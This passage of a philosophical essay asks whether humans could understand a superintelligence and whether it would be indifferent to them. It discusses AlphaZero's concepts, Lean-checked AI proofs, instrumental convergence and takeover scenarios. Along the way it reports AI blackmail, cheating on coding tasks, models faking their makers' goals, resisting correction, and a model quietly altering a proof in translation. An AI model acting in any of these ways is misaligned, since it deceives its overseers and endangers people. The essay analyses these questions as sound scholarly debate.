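Unlike Conitzer, the physicist David Deutsch is confident that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He calls them "universal explainers" in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he responds to the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that if we lacked something no amount of speed or memory could provide, part of the world would be inexplicable, and that believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural.

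The second half of the reply is not adequately argued. McGinn holds that something can have an ordinary explanation that one kind of mind cannot reach, without being supernatural. Chimpanzees can't learn quantum theory, for example, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch therefore needs a positive reason to think that human minds have no such limits.

The usual reason for thinking humans could understand a superintelligence comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, with the right program and enough time and memory, can carry out any procedure that any other computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the rules one at a time. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle work through every step it takes.

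The condition "enough time and memory" would be extremely hard to meet in practice. If a machine performs a quadrillion operations a second and a person performs one, the person would need about 32 million years to work through one second of the machine's computation. The person could also work through the steps without understanding them, just as a clerk could do all the arithmetic of a weather forecast by hand without learning anything about storms.

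The argument could also imply that ants are universal, because an ant's brain may well be complicated enough to count as a universal computer if someone could program it. People who believe in human universality have a sensible answer, which is that nobody can teach an ant to run such a program, while humans can learn to and in fact invented the idea. But this answer depends on the learner rather than the hardware, so it loses the support of Turing's theorem, which is about machines. There is no comparable theorem about learners, and the claim that humans can learn anything is therefore a conjecture based on how much they have learned so far.

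That record is impressive, but it would be hard for us to notice what is missing from it. Our languages can express every thought we have, or we can extend them until they do, but that doesn't mean they can express every possible thought. Someone who knew only whole numbers might think a notation that can represent all of them was complete, even though it can't represent a half. By similar reasoning, a chimpanzee that compared itself with an ant shortly before humans arrived might have concluded that the last great leap in intelligence had already happened.

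The comparison with chimpanzees is a better debating point than it first appears, but it does not settle whether humans could understand a superintelligence. Believers in universality can point to what chimpanzees lack, which is open-ended language and the mathematics that grew out of it, and ask what further ability of that kind there could be. Nobody has named one, but nobody could be expected to if Conitzer is right that there are options we could not have dreamed of.

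It is also unclear which humans count as universal learners. Many people never learn calculus, and most of us probably would not invent quantum theory even if we never aged and had a good library. If only some humans are universal learners, someone has to explain what separates them from the others, and if universality comes in degrees, there may be degrees above ours.

The ant comparison may be a fair guide to the practical effect of a superintelligence even if the machine would differ from us only in quantity, with more speed, more memory and the ability to do many things at once. Some people who expect only these differences conclude that the comparison is badly wrong. But a medieval lord whose enemies arrived with gunpowder could have learned the recipe in an afternoon, and he still had no time to learn it during the attack and no idea what was happening to his walls. A machine with expert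 knowledge of every science could put us in his position every day, even if we could eventually follow all of its thoughts.

The remedy depends on whether the obstacle is one of quantity or kind. If people lack time and memory, they can divide the work among many readers, build tools that summarize it, and make the machine wait. None of this would help with a concept that no human could form, just as no number of ants working together would form the idea of a farm.

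### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to look for evidence because machines have long been much better at it than people. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not have and teach them to some of the best players in the world.

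They began with the program's own choices. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. Its network turns each position along the way into a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred continuation at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step *t*:

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*

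The plus sign marks the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, and the minus sign marks one it rejected. Minimizing ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights, favours solutions that use only a few of the numbers. Each *v* is a candidate concept that might explain why the program preferred one plan to another. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The method assumes that the network stores concepts in this simple additive form, so it would miss any stored differently.

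To find the candidate concepts that something else could learn, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the right move in positions involving a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. A second test compared the remaining concepts with patterns in human games and removed 27.1 percent of them, so less than 2 percent of the candidates passed both tests.

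Four grandmasters then took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
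|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the sample was very small. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The later puzzles were different and may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions. A player who had learned only that the natural-looking move was usually wrong might also have improved.

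The players' comments are more persuasive than the scores. In one position a grandmaster put a bishop on an obvious square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further up the board, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and in one continuation White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the bishop goes straight to that square, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster had missed both the move and the reason for it, but after seeing the analysis called the move "clever" and correctly explained what it provoked.

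Another lesson, on taking space on the board instead of winning back lost material, failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before the lesson but rejected it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players give too much weight to rules of thumb that AlphaZero never learned, such as getting the king to safety early. They also found that players often mentioned the right move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

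The test that removed 97.6 percent of the concepts used a weaker program, not people, and many of the candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the figure is not the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that is beyond us. But the study selected concepts that were easy to teach and gave them to exceptional pupils. It is good evidence that at least a few humans can grasp some superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't show how much is beyond human reach. Chess is also a game that people invented, with pieces and rules that every player knows, so even AlphaZero's strangest plans are about things that humans already have concepts for.

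### Checking a proof without following it

In mathematics, there is a way to trust a result even when nobody has followed the reasons for it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Hundreds of the questions they address had been open until then. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the work came from an unreleased model, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, so most are presumably still unsolved.

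Many of the manuscripts came with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its assumptions, so mathematicians can confirm the outcome even if none of them can follow the reasons. They still have to read the theorem's statement in Lean to make sure it is the intended one, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

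Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42 percent of the main results had this protection. People have to check the others by reading the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

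Passing the check doesn't mean that the written proof is right, either, because an AI may correct an error while translating the proof into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When asked to put the argument into Lean, Astra used the correct factors, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and produced a proof that passed.

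They found similar mismatches in a much larger proof. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI said its model had found a case where they do not. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has. The closest Lean version needs five, which makes it a weaker claim. In another place, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean check gives no assurance that the written proof is right, but they do not say the proof is wrong.

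Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two separate proofs. If so, mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true without knowing whether the reasons they have been reading are good. This problem would be much worse with a superintelligence, which could give people a correct answer and a readable explanation that had little to do with each other.

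Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous and resolving the ambiguity is harder than any problem a computer can solve. A careful reader can still compare one particular paper with its Lean code, as they did.

Some of the manuscripts are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Humans also write unintelligible papers, so this is weak evidence that the ideas are beyond human reach. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, but that is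 a complaint about the writing, and OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases. Somebody also understood one of the papers well enough to find the sign error.

Specialists who work through such results sometimes find familiar material. An earlier mathematical result from Astra combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American. The model had made a connection that people had missed, and a person who knew the field could see why it worked.

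An AI's work can also seem incomprehensible when it is only secret. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Mathematicians outside the committee can't follow or check the proof because they don't have it.

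Machine-checked proofs are probably the most favorable case for trusting a mind we cannot follow, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step and a computer can check each one. If a superintelligence proposed a new treatment for a disease, doctors could at least run a trial. If it proposed a way to reorganize a country's economy, no proof checker like Lean could verify the plan, and there would be no second country to test it on. People would have to understand some of the reasons for the plan or trust the superintelligence about the outcome.

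## Whether a superior mind would treat humans as humans treat ants

Trusting a superintelligence about an outcome makes sense only if it gives human interests some weight, and according to the indifference claim it would give them hardly any. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark retells Hawking's story of a dam that floods an anthill, and explains that the builder doesn't hate the ants but has goals that aren't aligned with theirs.

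Two facts about the builder doom the ants. Nothing the builder wants protects them, and the dam needs the valley they live in. A builder who was fond of ants could move the nest, and a nest on high ground would be in nobody's way. For a superintelligence to destroy humanity in the same manner, two premises must be true:

1. The machine's goals give no weight to human survival.
2. Its projects conflict with human survival.

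The dam story shows that both can be true of someone who bears no ill will, but not that either would be true of a machine.

### Why a machine might want what humans need

The usual support for the second premise is instrumental convergence, the idea Hawking took from Omohundro that survival and resources help with almost any goal. In the Reddit session that Tegmark reproduced, a biologist objected that living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured the ones that reproduced most, and that an AI has no such history. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any drives, but he stood by his prediction because survival and resources would be useful to it too.

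In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the researcher Katja Grace (2022) gives an example of how this produces conflict. One person wants everything to be red, and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy in a world of red cubes, but they become rivals if either project might fail for lack of energy.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, applies the idea to humans in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that plants and animals contain energy, and that an indifferent machine would harvest it as long as the energy was worth more than the resources needed to collect it. The sun's much larger supply wouldn't save us, because the machine could take both. It could also kill everyone indirectly, by surrounding the sun with collectors and letting the Earth freeze. Soares adds that people who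 had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival, so the first would have a reason to get rid of them. A commenter on his essay doubts this last point, since several AI guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the humans alive.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, Soares and Yudkowsky say the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that the AI consumes the Earth for resources.

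Grace thinks instrumental convergence proves less than this. She would like some good romance, and she admits that ruling the universe would probably help, if it took no effort or resources. But it would take enormous amounts of both, so she doesn't consider it. Taking over would be easier for a superintelligence than for her, but nobody has shown that it would be easy enough to be the best way of reaching most goals. The time a goal allows also matters, because a machine whose only goal is to win its current timed chess game would gain nothing from a plan that takes a century.

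A system can also pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit and does nothing else. Grace imagines a more ambitious one that renovates the house, pays for research and eventually builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. Systems could fall anywhere between the two, and buyers may not want the ambitious kind. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who pursues the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

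Her last objection is that the same reasoning would prove that corporations will kill everyone, since they pursue goals that differ from ours and gather power along the way. A good answer is that corporations consist of people and can't do without them, but this means that instrumental convergence is not enough by itself. The second premise is plausible for a machine that has large, long-term goals, pursues them relentlessly and no longer needs people, but much less plausible for a machine that lacks even one of these features.

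### Ants are still here

Humans have built over anthills for thousands of years without exterminating ants. Grace similarly observes that elephants are far cleverer than gnats but have in no sense beaten them. Taken literally, the ant comparison suggests that a superintelligence would kill the people in its way and ignore the rest.

The reply is that ants survive because of human limitations and needs. People cover only a small part of the land with concrete, and they keep forests and fields for their own purposes, which suits ants. A machine that didn't breathe or eat would have no such reason to preserve our surroundings. Soares thinks horses are a better comparison. Their numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and the rest survive because some people like horses. He expects something similar to happen to cows if laboratories learn to grow meat.

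This reply may well be right, but the comparison with ants does not support it. The reply relies on a theory about how a very powerful machine would use resources, and the survival of ants is, if anything, mild evidence against the reply.

Giving something little weight is also very different from giving it none. A commenter named Paul makes this point in a response to Soares, guessing that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, which he thinks would make very little difference to it in the long run.

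Suppose that keeping humans alive takes a share *c* of the machine's resources, and that the machine is willing to give up a share *w* to do it. It spares them whenever *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a trillionth, *w* can be almost nothing. Paul notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more on protecting the environment or even on treating fictional characters well. The way people treat ants is at best evidence that a superintelligence would give humans little weight, and on these figures a little weight would be enough for it to spare them.

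Soares answers that his essay is only about a machine that doesn't care at all. He also thinks making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human goals completely. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Suppose that, among a billion other things, an AI wanted free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Or it might preserve humans only after editing them to suit its taste, much as a conservationist with enough power might remove mosquitoes from nature.

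These examples show that a little concern can go badly wrong, but not that it usually would. In some of them people survive, though perhaps unhappily. Even Paul thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, partly because AI systems at war with each other might not be able to spare even a few days for our sake.

### Ants did not make humans

Ants had no influence over what humans would want, but people will build the first superintelligence, if anyone does, and can try to give it goals that take human interests into account.

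Trying to give a machine our goals may not be enough, depending on how closely they need to match. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile. A superintelligence that shared all of them except the love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever. Grace replies that a human face is fragile in the same sense, because it looks badly wrong without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but programs that learn from thousands of photographs hardly ever do, and their faces are usually convincing. If an AI learned human values as well as it learned faces, the remaining errors might be no larger than the differences between one decent person and another.

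Faces are an easier case, however, because anyone can see whether the picture is right. Grace acknowledges that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the goals its makers wanted, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent good, because it may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it has more options. As makers of AI, people therefore have an opportunity that ants never had, but nobody knows how good it is.

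### Whether humans could trade

Humans can also talk and bargain. People who suggest that a superintelligence might trade with us often hear the reply "We don't trade with ants", which Grace (2023) used as an essay title. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't just take. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong, because ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers, chase insects off crops and check for leaks behind walls, and we can't force them to do any of this.

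She estimates the ants' wages. An ant eats about two milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need two kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar, which she raises to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony can carry off perhaps 70 grams of meat a day from a carcass, which is probably more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. The arrangement would suit both sides, but it fails because nobody can explain it to the ants. A superintelligence would not have this problem with us, because even if most of its ideas were beyond us, we could easily understand a simple offer such as "go over there and we won't kill you."

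Ants can do things that humans can't, but an advanced AI might eventually do everything that humans can. Grace admits this, though she doubts it would happen as soon as AI became powerful. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner. Similarly, horses could follow instructions and worked for hay, but this did them little good once cars were cheaper.

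Grace is right about why people don't trade with ants, so "we don't trade with ants" is a poor reason to think that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans. But being able to talk would protect people only as long as they had something to offer. They could always offer to stay out of the way, though this is worth little to a machine that can easily remove them.

### AI learns from human writing

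Unlike humans, who learned nothing from ants, today's language models are trained on enormous quantities of human writing, and they might pick up human concerns along with human language. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the evidence suggests they do. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks by another Claude model, and antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human.

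This is a fair answer to the word "alien", but not a very comforting one. After someone else reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader commented that a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because that person's preferences would probably be selfish. Humans are also the ones who flood anthills, so if an AI learned to treat weaker creatures as people do, the ant comparison would fit it better than it fits a truly alien mind.

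A humanlike AI might treat people as people treat each other, which is often much better than how they treat ants. Human writing contains many examples of both kinds of treatment. Training on it makes complete indifference less likely, but we can't infer from this which kind a much more powerful system would adopt.

### Predicting a mind that nobody can understand

Some people argue that a superior mind would be both incomprehensible and indifferent to humans. They face the charge that their argument defeats itself, because nobody can know that an incomprehensible mind would be indifferent.

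Barnett and colleagues quote Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that an AI's mature preferences are "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". These two claims are consistent, although they seem open to this charge. Someone who cannot predict a lottery's winning numbers can still predict that a particular ticket will lose.

We can predict that the ticket will lose because we know that a lottery has millions of equally likely results and only one matches the ticket. To make a similar prediction about an AI's goals, we need to know that training is like a random draw from a vast range of goals, few of which are good for humans. If training strongly favours humanlike goals, a good outcome for us is more likely. So the prediction depends on knowing quite a lot about training, and a person who claimed to know nothing about the machine couldn't make it.

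A second reply is that general tendencies can be predictable even when particular plans are not, much as a chess player can expect to lose to an engine without knowing which moves it will play. Instrumental convergence is supposed to be one such tendency, so we can expect a machine to seek energy without knowing its goals.

This reply is compatible with much of the incomprehension claim. Humans might still be unable to predict the machine's next step or to form the concepts it uses to plan. But the reply is incompatible with Urban's stronger view that there is no way to know what a superintelligence will do. It assumes that the machine has goals, that it chooses effective means to them, and that matter and energy are among those means. It also assumes that the machine has no reason to keep humans alive that humans have failed to think of. Humans keep ants in ant farms for reasons an ant couldn't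 imagine, so this last assumption is awkward for anyone who believes the machine's reasons would be far beyond us.

If we can know nothing about a superintelligence, we can't know that it would be kind. The charge of self-defeat therefore removes a reason to expect disaster but gives no reason to expect safety. Not knowing its intentions would itself be a reason for caution, just as few people would board an aircraft if they knew nothing about the pilot's intentions.

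### Whether anything could count against the prediction

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, and say they wrote their essay because critics keep telling them that their work will destroy the world. Their main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of evidence. They think a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should predict something about the systems we have now, though they agree it would be unreasonable to ask for proof from an existing superintelligence. If the theory only predicts what later systems will do, no observation can count against it until it is too late.

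Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that millions of people used AI every day and rarely, if ever, caught it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

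They also reject the idea that humanity will get only one try. They expect many intermediate systems between a harmless AI and one that could conquer the world, and people can observe and correct these. Microsoft already falls between those extremes, since nobody could easily shut it down and it couldn't easily take over the world.

One commenter on the republished essay replies that many arguments about AI risk are logical, not empirical. There may be good reasons to think that a dangerous behaviour will appear only in very capable systems. For instance, evolution selected humans for having children, but they pursued other aims once they were clever enough. The commenter adds that when researchers produce a worrying behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it because the test was artificial. This complaint is reasonable, but a logical argument depends on its premises, and premises about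 how training works need evidence.

Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution is a poor guide to AI because it can adjust only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network. One reply is that developers don't choose those adjustments one by one. They write a fairly simple rule for scoring the network's output, often by trial and error, and the rule determines the adjustments. Access to every connection therefore doesn't give developers fine control over the goals the network develops.

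The cookie analogy is persuasive because we know a lot about coworkers, hardly any of whom are poisoners. We have no such record for superintelligences. If both a trustworthy AI and a treacherous one would be friendly while they were weak, friendliness does little to tell them apart, and the optimistic theory is no easier to test than the pessimistic one. But if blackmail and cheating make Yudkowsky and Soares's theory more probable, long stretches of good behaviour must make it at least slightly less probable. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when they accept the first kind of evidence and dismiss the second. It is too strong when applied to the whole indifference claim, because researchers can test whether existing systems seek resources or resist correction.

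### Chaos and steering

Even if both premises are true, the machine might still fail to destroy anyone. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, from the blog Internet of Bugs, gives a reason to think it would fail. In a chaotic system, a difference too small to measure eventually grows into a very large one, which is why nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than a couple of weeks ahead. Each human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, and billions of people constantly respond to one another, so humanity's response to an attack would be even less predictable than the weather. A machine that could foresee every countermeasure, and every countermeasure to its own next move, would have to break the laws of science.

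The point about prediction is correct, and a little arithmetic shows why greater intelligence wouldn't help much. If a forecaster's error starts at *δ* and doubles every *D* days, it reaches an unacceptable size *Δ* after

*T* = *D* × log₂(*Δ*/*δ*)

days. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten doublings. If errors double every two days, that means 20 more days of useful forecasts.

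An agent can steer a system without predicting it far ahead. A cyclist can't say which way the bicycle will wobble an hour from now, but can keep it upright by constantly making small corrections before errors have time to grow. Likewise, hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without forecasting any flock's flight. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can, but that in a contest it only has to do better than its opponent.

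Chaos rules out the perfect simulation of humanity that Internet of Bugs ridicules, but not a machine that watches what people do and adapts faster than they can. The possibility of such a machine doesn't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that any superintelligence that tried to kill us "would succeed". A review of their book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists this among the questions they have not settled. Steering works only if the corrections arrive in time and are strong enough. A cyclist who hits a patch of ice may fall anyway, and a machine can't correct anything once someone has cut its power.

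## The objection that the argument is circular

Whether people could cut off a superintelligence's power in time matters only if somebody can build one. Critics say that defenders of the ant argument argue in a circle when they try to explain how anyone would build it. The critics are right about one use of the ant comparison, but some of the other arguments they object to have a different fault.

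The circle appears in exchanges like this one. A sceptic asks how an AI could build a better AI when nobody knows how. The defender answers that the AI would find ways people can't imagine, just as ants can't imagine how people put up a building. The sceptic then asks how the AI became so much more able than people, and the defender says by building better AI.

Call the first AI that people build A₀, the one it builds A₁, and so on up to Aₙ, the superintelligence. The sceptic asked how A₀ could build A₁, and the defender answered that the AI "would find ways people can't imagine". Aₙ might be able to do that, but people built A₀, and nothing suggests that it is as far above them as they are above ants. The defender therefore uses an ability of Aₙ to explain how A₀ builds A₁, and then explains that ability by the steps that led to Aₙ, including the step from A₀ to A₁.

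Suppose someone asks how a man who owned nothing bought his first house, and is told that he used the rent from his other houses. Rent could explain how he bought the tenth house but not the first. Similarly, someone who asks how A₅₀ would build A₅₁ may have to accept that no human could understand the answer.

The defender has a better reply to the sceptic that doesn't depend on the ant comparison. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but engineers know how to build an AI slightly better than last year's, because they keep doing it. If A₀ were as good at this work as they are, it could use their methods. People can investigate whether any system is that good and whether small improvements would ever add up to a superintelligence.

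### A circle, a gap and a slide

An argument is circular when it has a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion could accept. The exchange is circular if the defender offers it as a reason to believe that a superintelligence will exist, because a sceptic who doubts this has no reason to accept a premise about what the superintelligence would be clever enough to do. More facts about ants wouldn't provide that reason, so the defender needs a premise that the sceptic can accept before accepting the conclusion.

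Leaving out a mechanism makes an argument incomplete, not circular. People chewed willow bark for pain long before anyone knew why it worked, and they were right to expect relief because it had helped before. Similarly, someone could predict better AI from the record of past improvement without knowing how the next improvement will work. The prediction becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the record, but none of its premises depends on the conclusion.

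People who start from the conditional reading of the ant argument can also end up believing premise 1, that there will be a superintelligence, without having argued for it. They spend so long on what such a machine would do that they stop asking whether there will be one. The remedy is to state the conclusion as a conditional again, or to say how likely a superintelligence is.

### Why recursion is not circular

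Recursive self-improvement can itself sound circular, since it means that AI gets better because AI gets better at improving AI. But mathematicians use recursion all the time without going round in a circle. The factorial of a number, written with an exclamation mark, has this definition:

0! = 1

*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1)! for every whole number *n* above 0

The second line uses factorials to define factorials. This works because each value depends only on a smaller one, and the chain stops at 0. To find 3!, we need 2!, which needs 1!, which needs 0!, and the answer is 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6. Mathematicians call a definition like this well founded. Without the first line, we could go on looking up smaller numbers forever.

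An account of an intelligence explosion needs the same two parts:

- **Starting point:** people build a system, A₀, that can improve AI.
- **Step:** any system Aₖ that can improve AI builds a more capable system, Aₖ₊₁, that can improve AI too.

If both are true, the chain continues without circularity. Similarly, programmers write many compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, in the same language those compilers translate. This works because somebody wrote an earlier compiler in a different language.

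Not every improvement counts as a step. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but buying these does not make it better at improving itself. The system would have to design a faster kind of memory, for example. He thinks the most important steps will probably need new algorithms.

A well-founded chain of improvements may still produce only a small total gain. If the first improvement adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds two units. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... He is right, but this series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20, which is not explosive growth. The step therefore needs a claim about how large the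 improvements are and how quickly they come.

### Good's machine and its beginnings

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is already superintelligent. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

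Good's paper is a little older than its usual date of 1965, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the central paragraph. Good based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished the first draft that April.

The argument is not circular, because it is conditional. Good describes what would happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and he leaves it to humans to invent the first one. The argument would be circular only if someone used it to explain where the first machine came from.

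But "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine could be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Good probably assumes that a machine that designs better than its makers could improve on their work. This is plausible, but he compares the machine with individual people, and a large team would presumably have built it. The machine might be a better designer than each member of the team but not better than the team as a whole. Its design might also be so close to the best possible one that little could be improved.

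Good also thought that somebody would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his remarks, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. The famous paragraph gives no support for this prediction. Elsewhere in the paper, Good replies to B. V. Bowden, a British scientist who saw no point in building a machine only as clever as a person. Good thought that if anyone could build a machine that clever, spending twice as much would probably produce an ultraintelligent one. This at least suggests a route from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence, but Good was guessing that twice the money would be enough.

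Good (1962) had already given a much fuller account of how the process might begin, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggests that people should first try to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expects this step to be most of the difficulty, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution and its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. People who could build the lizard machine could probably build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the cost, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one.

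This version is sound in form, because people supply the starting point and the machine does nothing beyond human imagination until it has learned what its makers know. Good also considers that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he proposes letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The argument's premises are much weaker than its form. The time evolution took is a poor guide to what engineers will find difficult. Good himself mentions that computers could already play draughts, which no lizard can, though nobody could yet build a machine with a lizard's general abilities. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also admits that machine intelligence may have a ceiling, which would leave machines extremely useful for retrieving information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thinks a ceiling is unlikely but doesn't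 explain why.

Later writers often begin at a similar point. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events leading from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity, and Hawking's intelligence explosion starts with an AI that is better than people at designing AI. Neither starting point requires a machine that exceeds us as far as we exceed ants.

### When a definition does the work

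Yampolskiy wrote his paper in reply to Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had given six reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow explosively. Walsh thought one of the strongest was that people confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. A brilliant chess player, for instance, may not know how to build a better chess program.

Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans in all domains. It would therefore be better at AI research, and could improve its successors up to any limit set by physics or theory.

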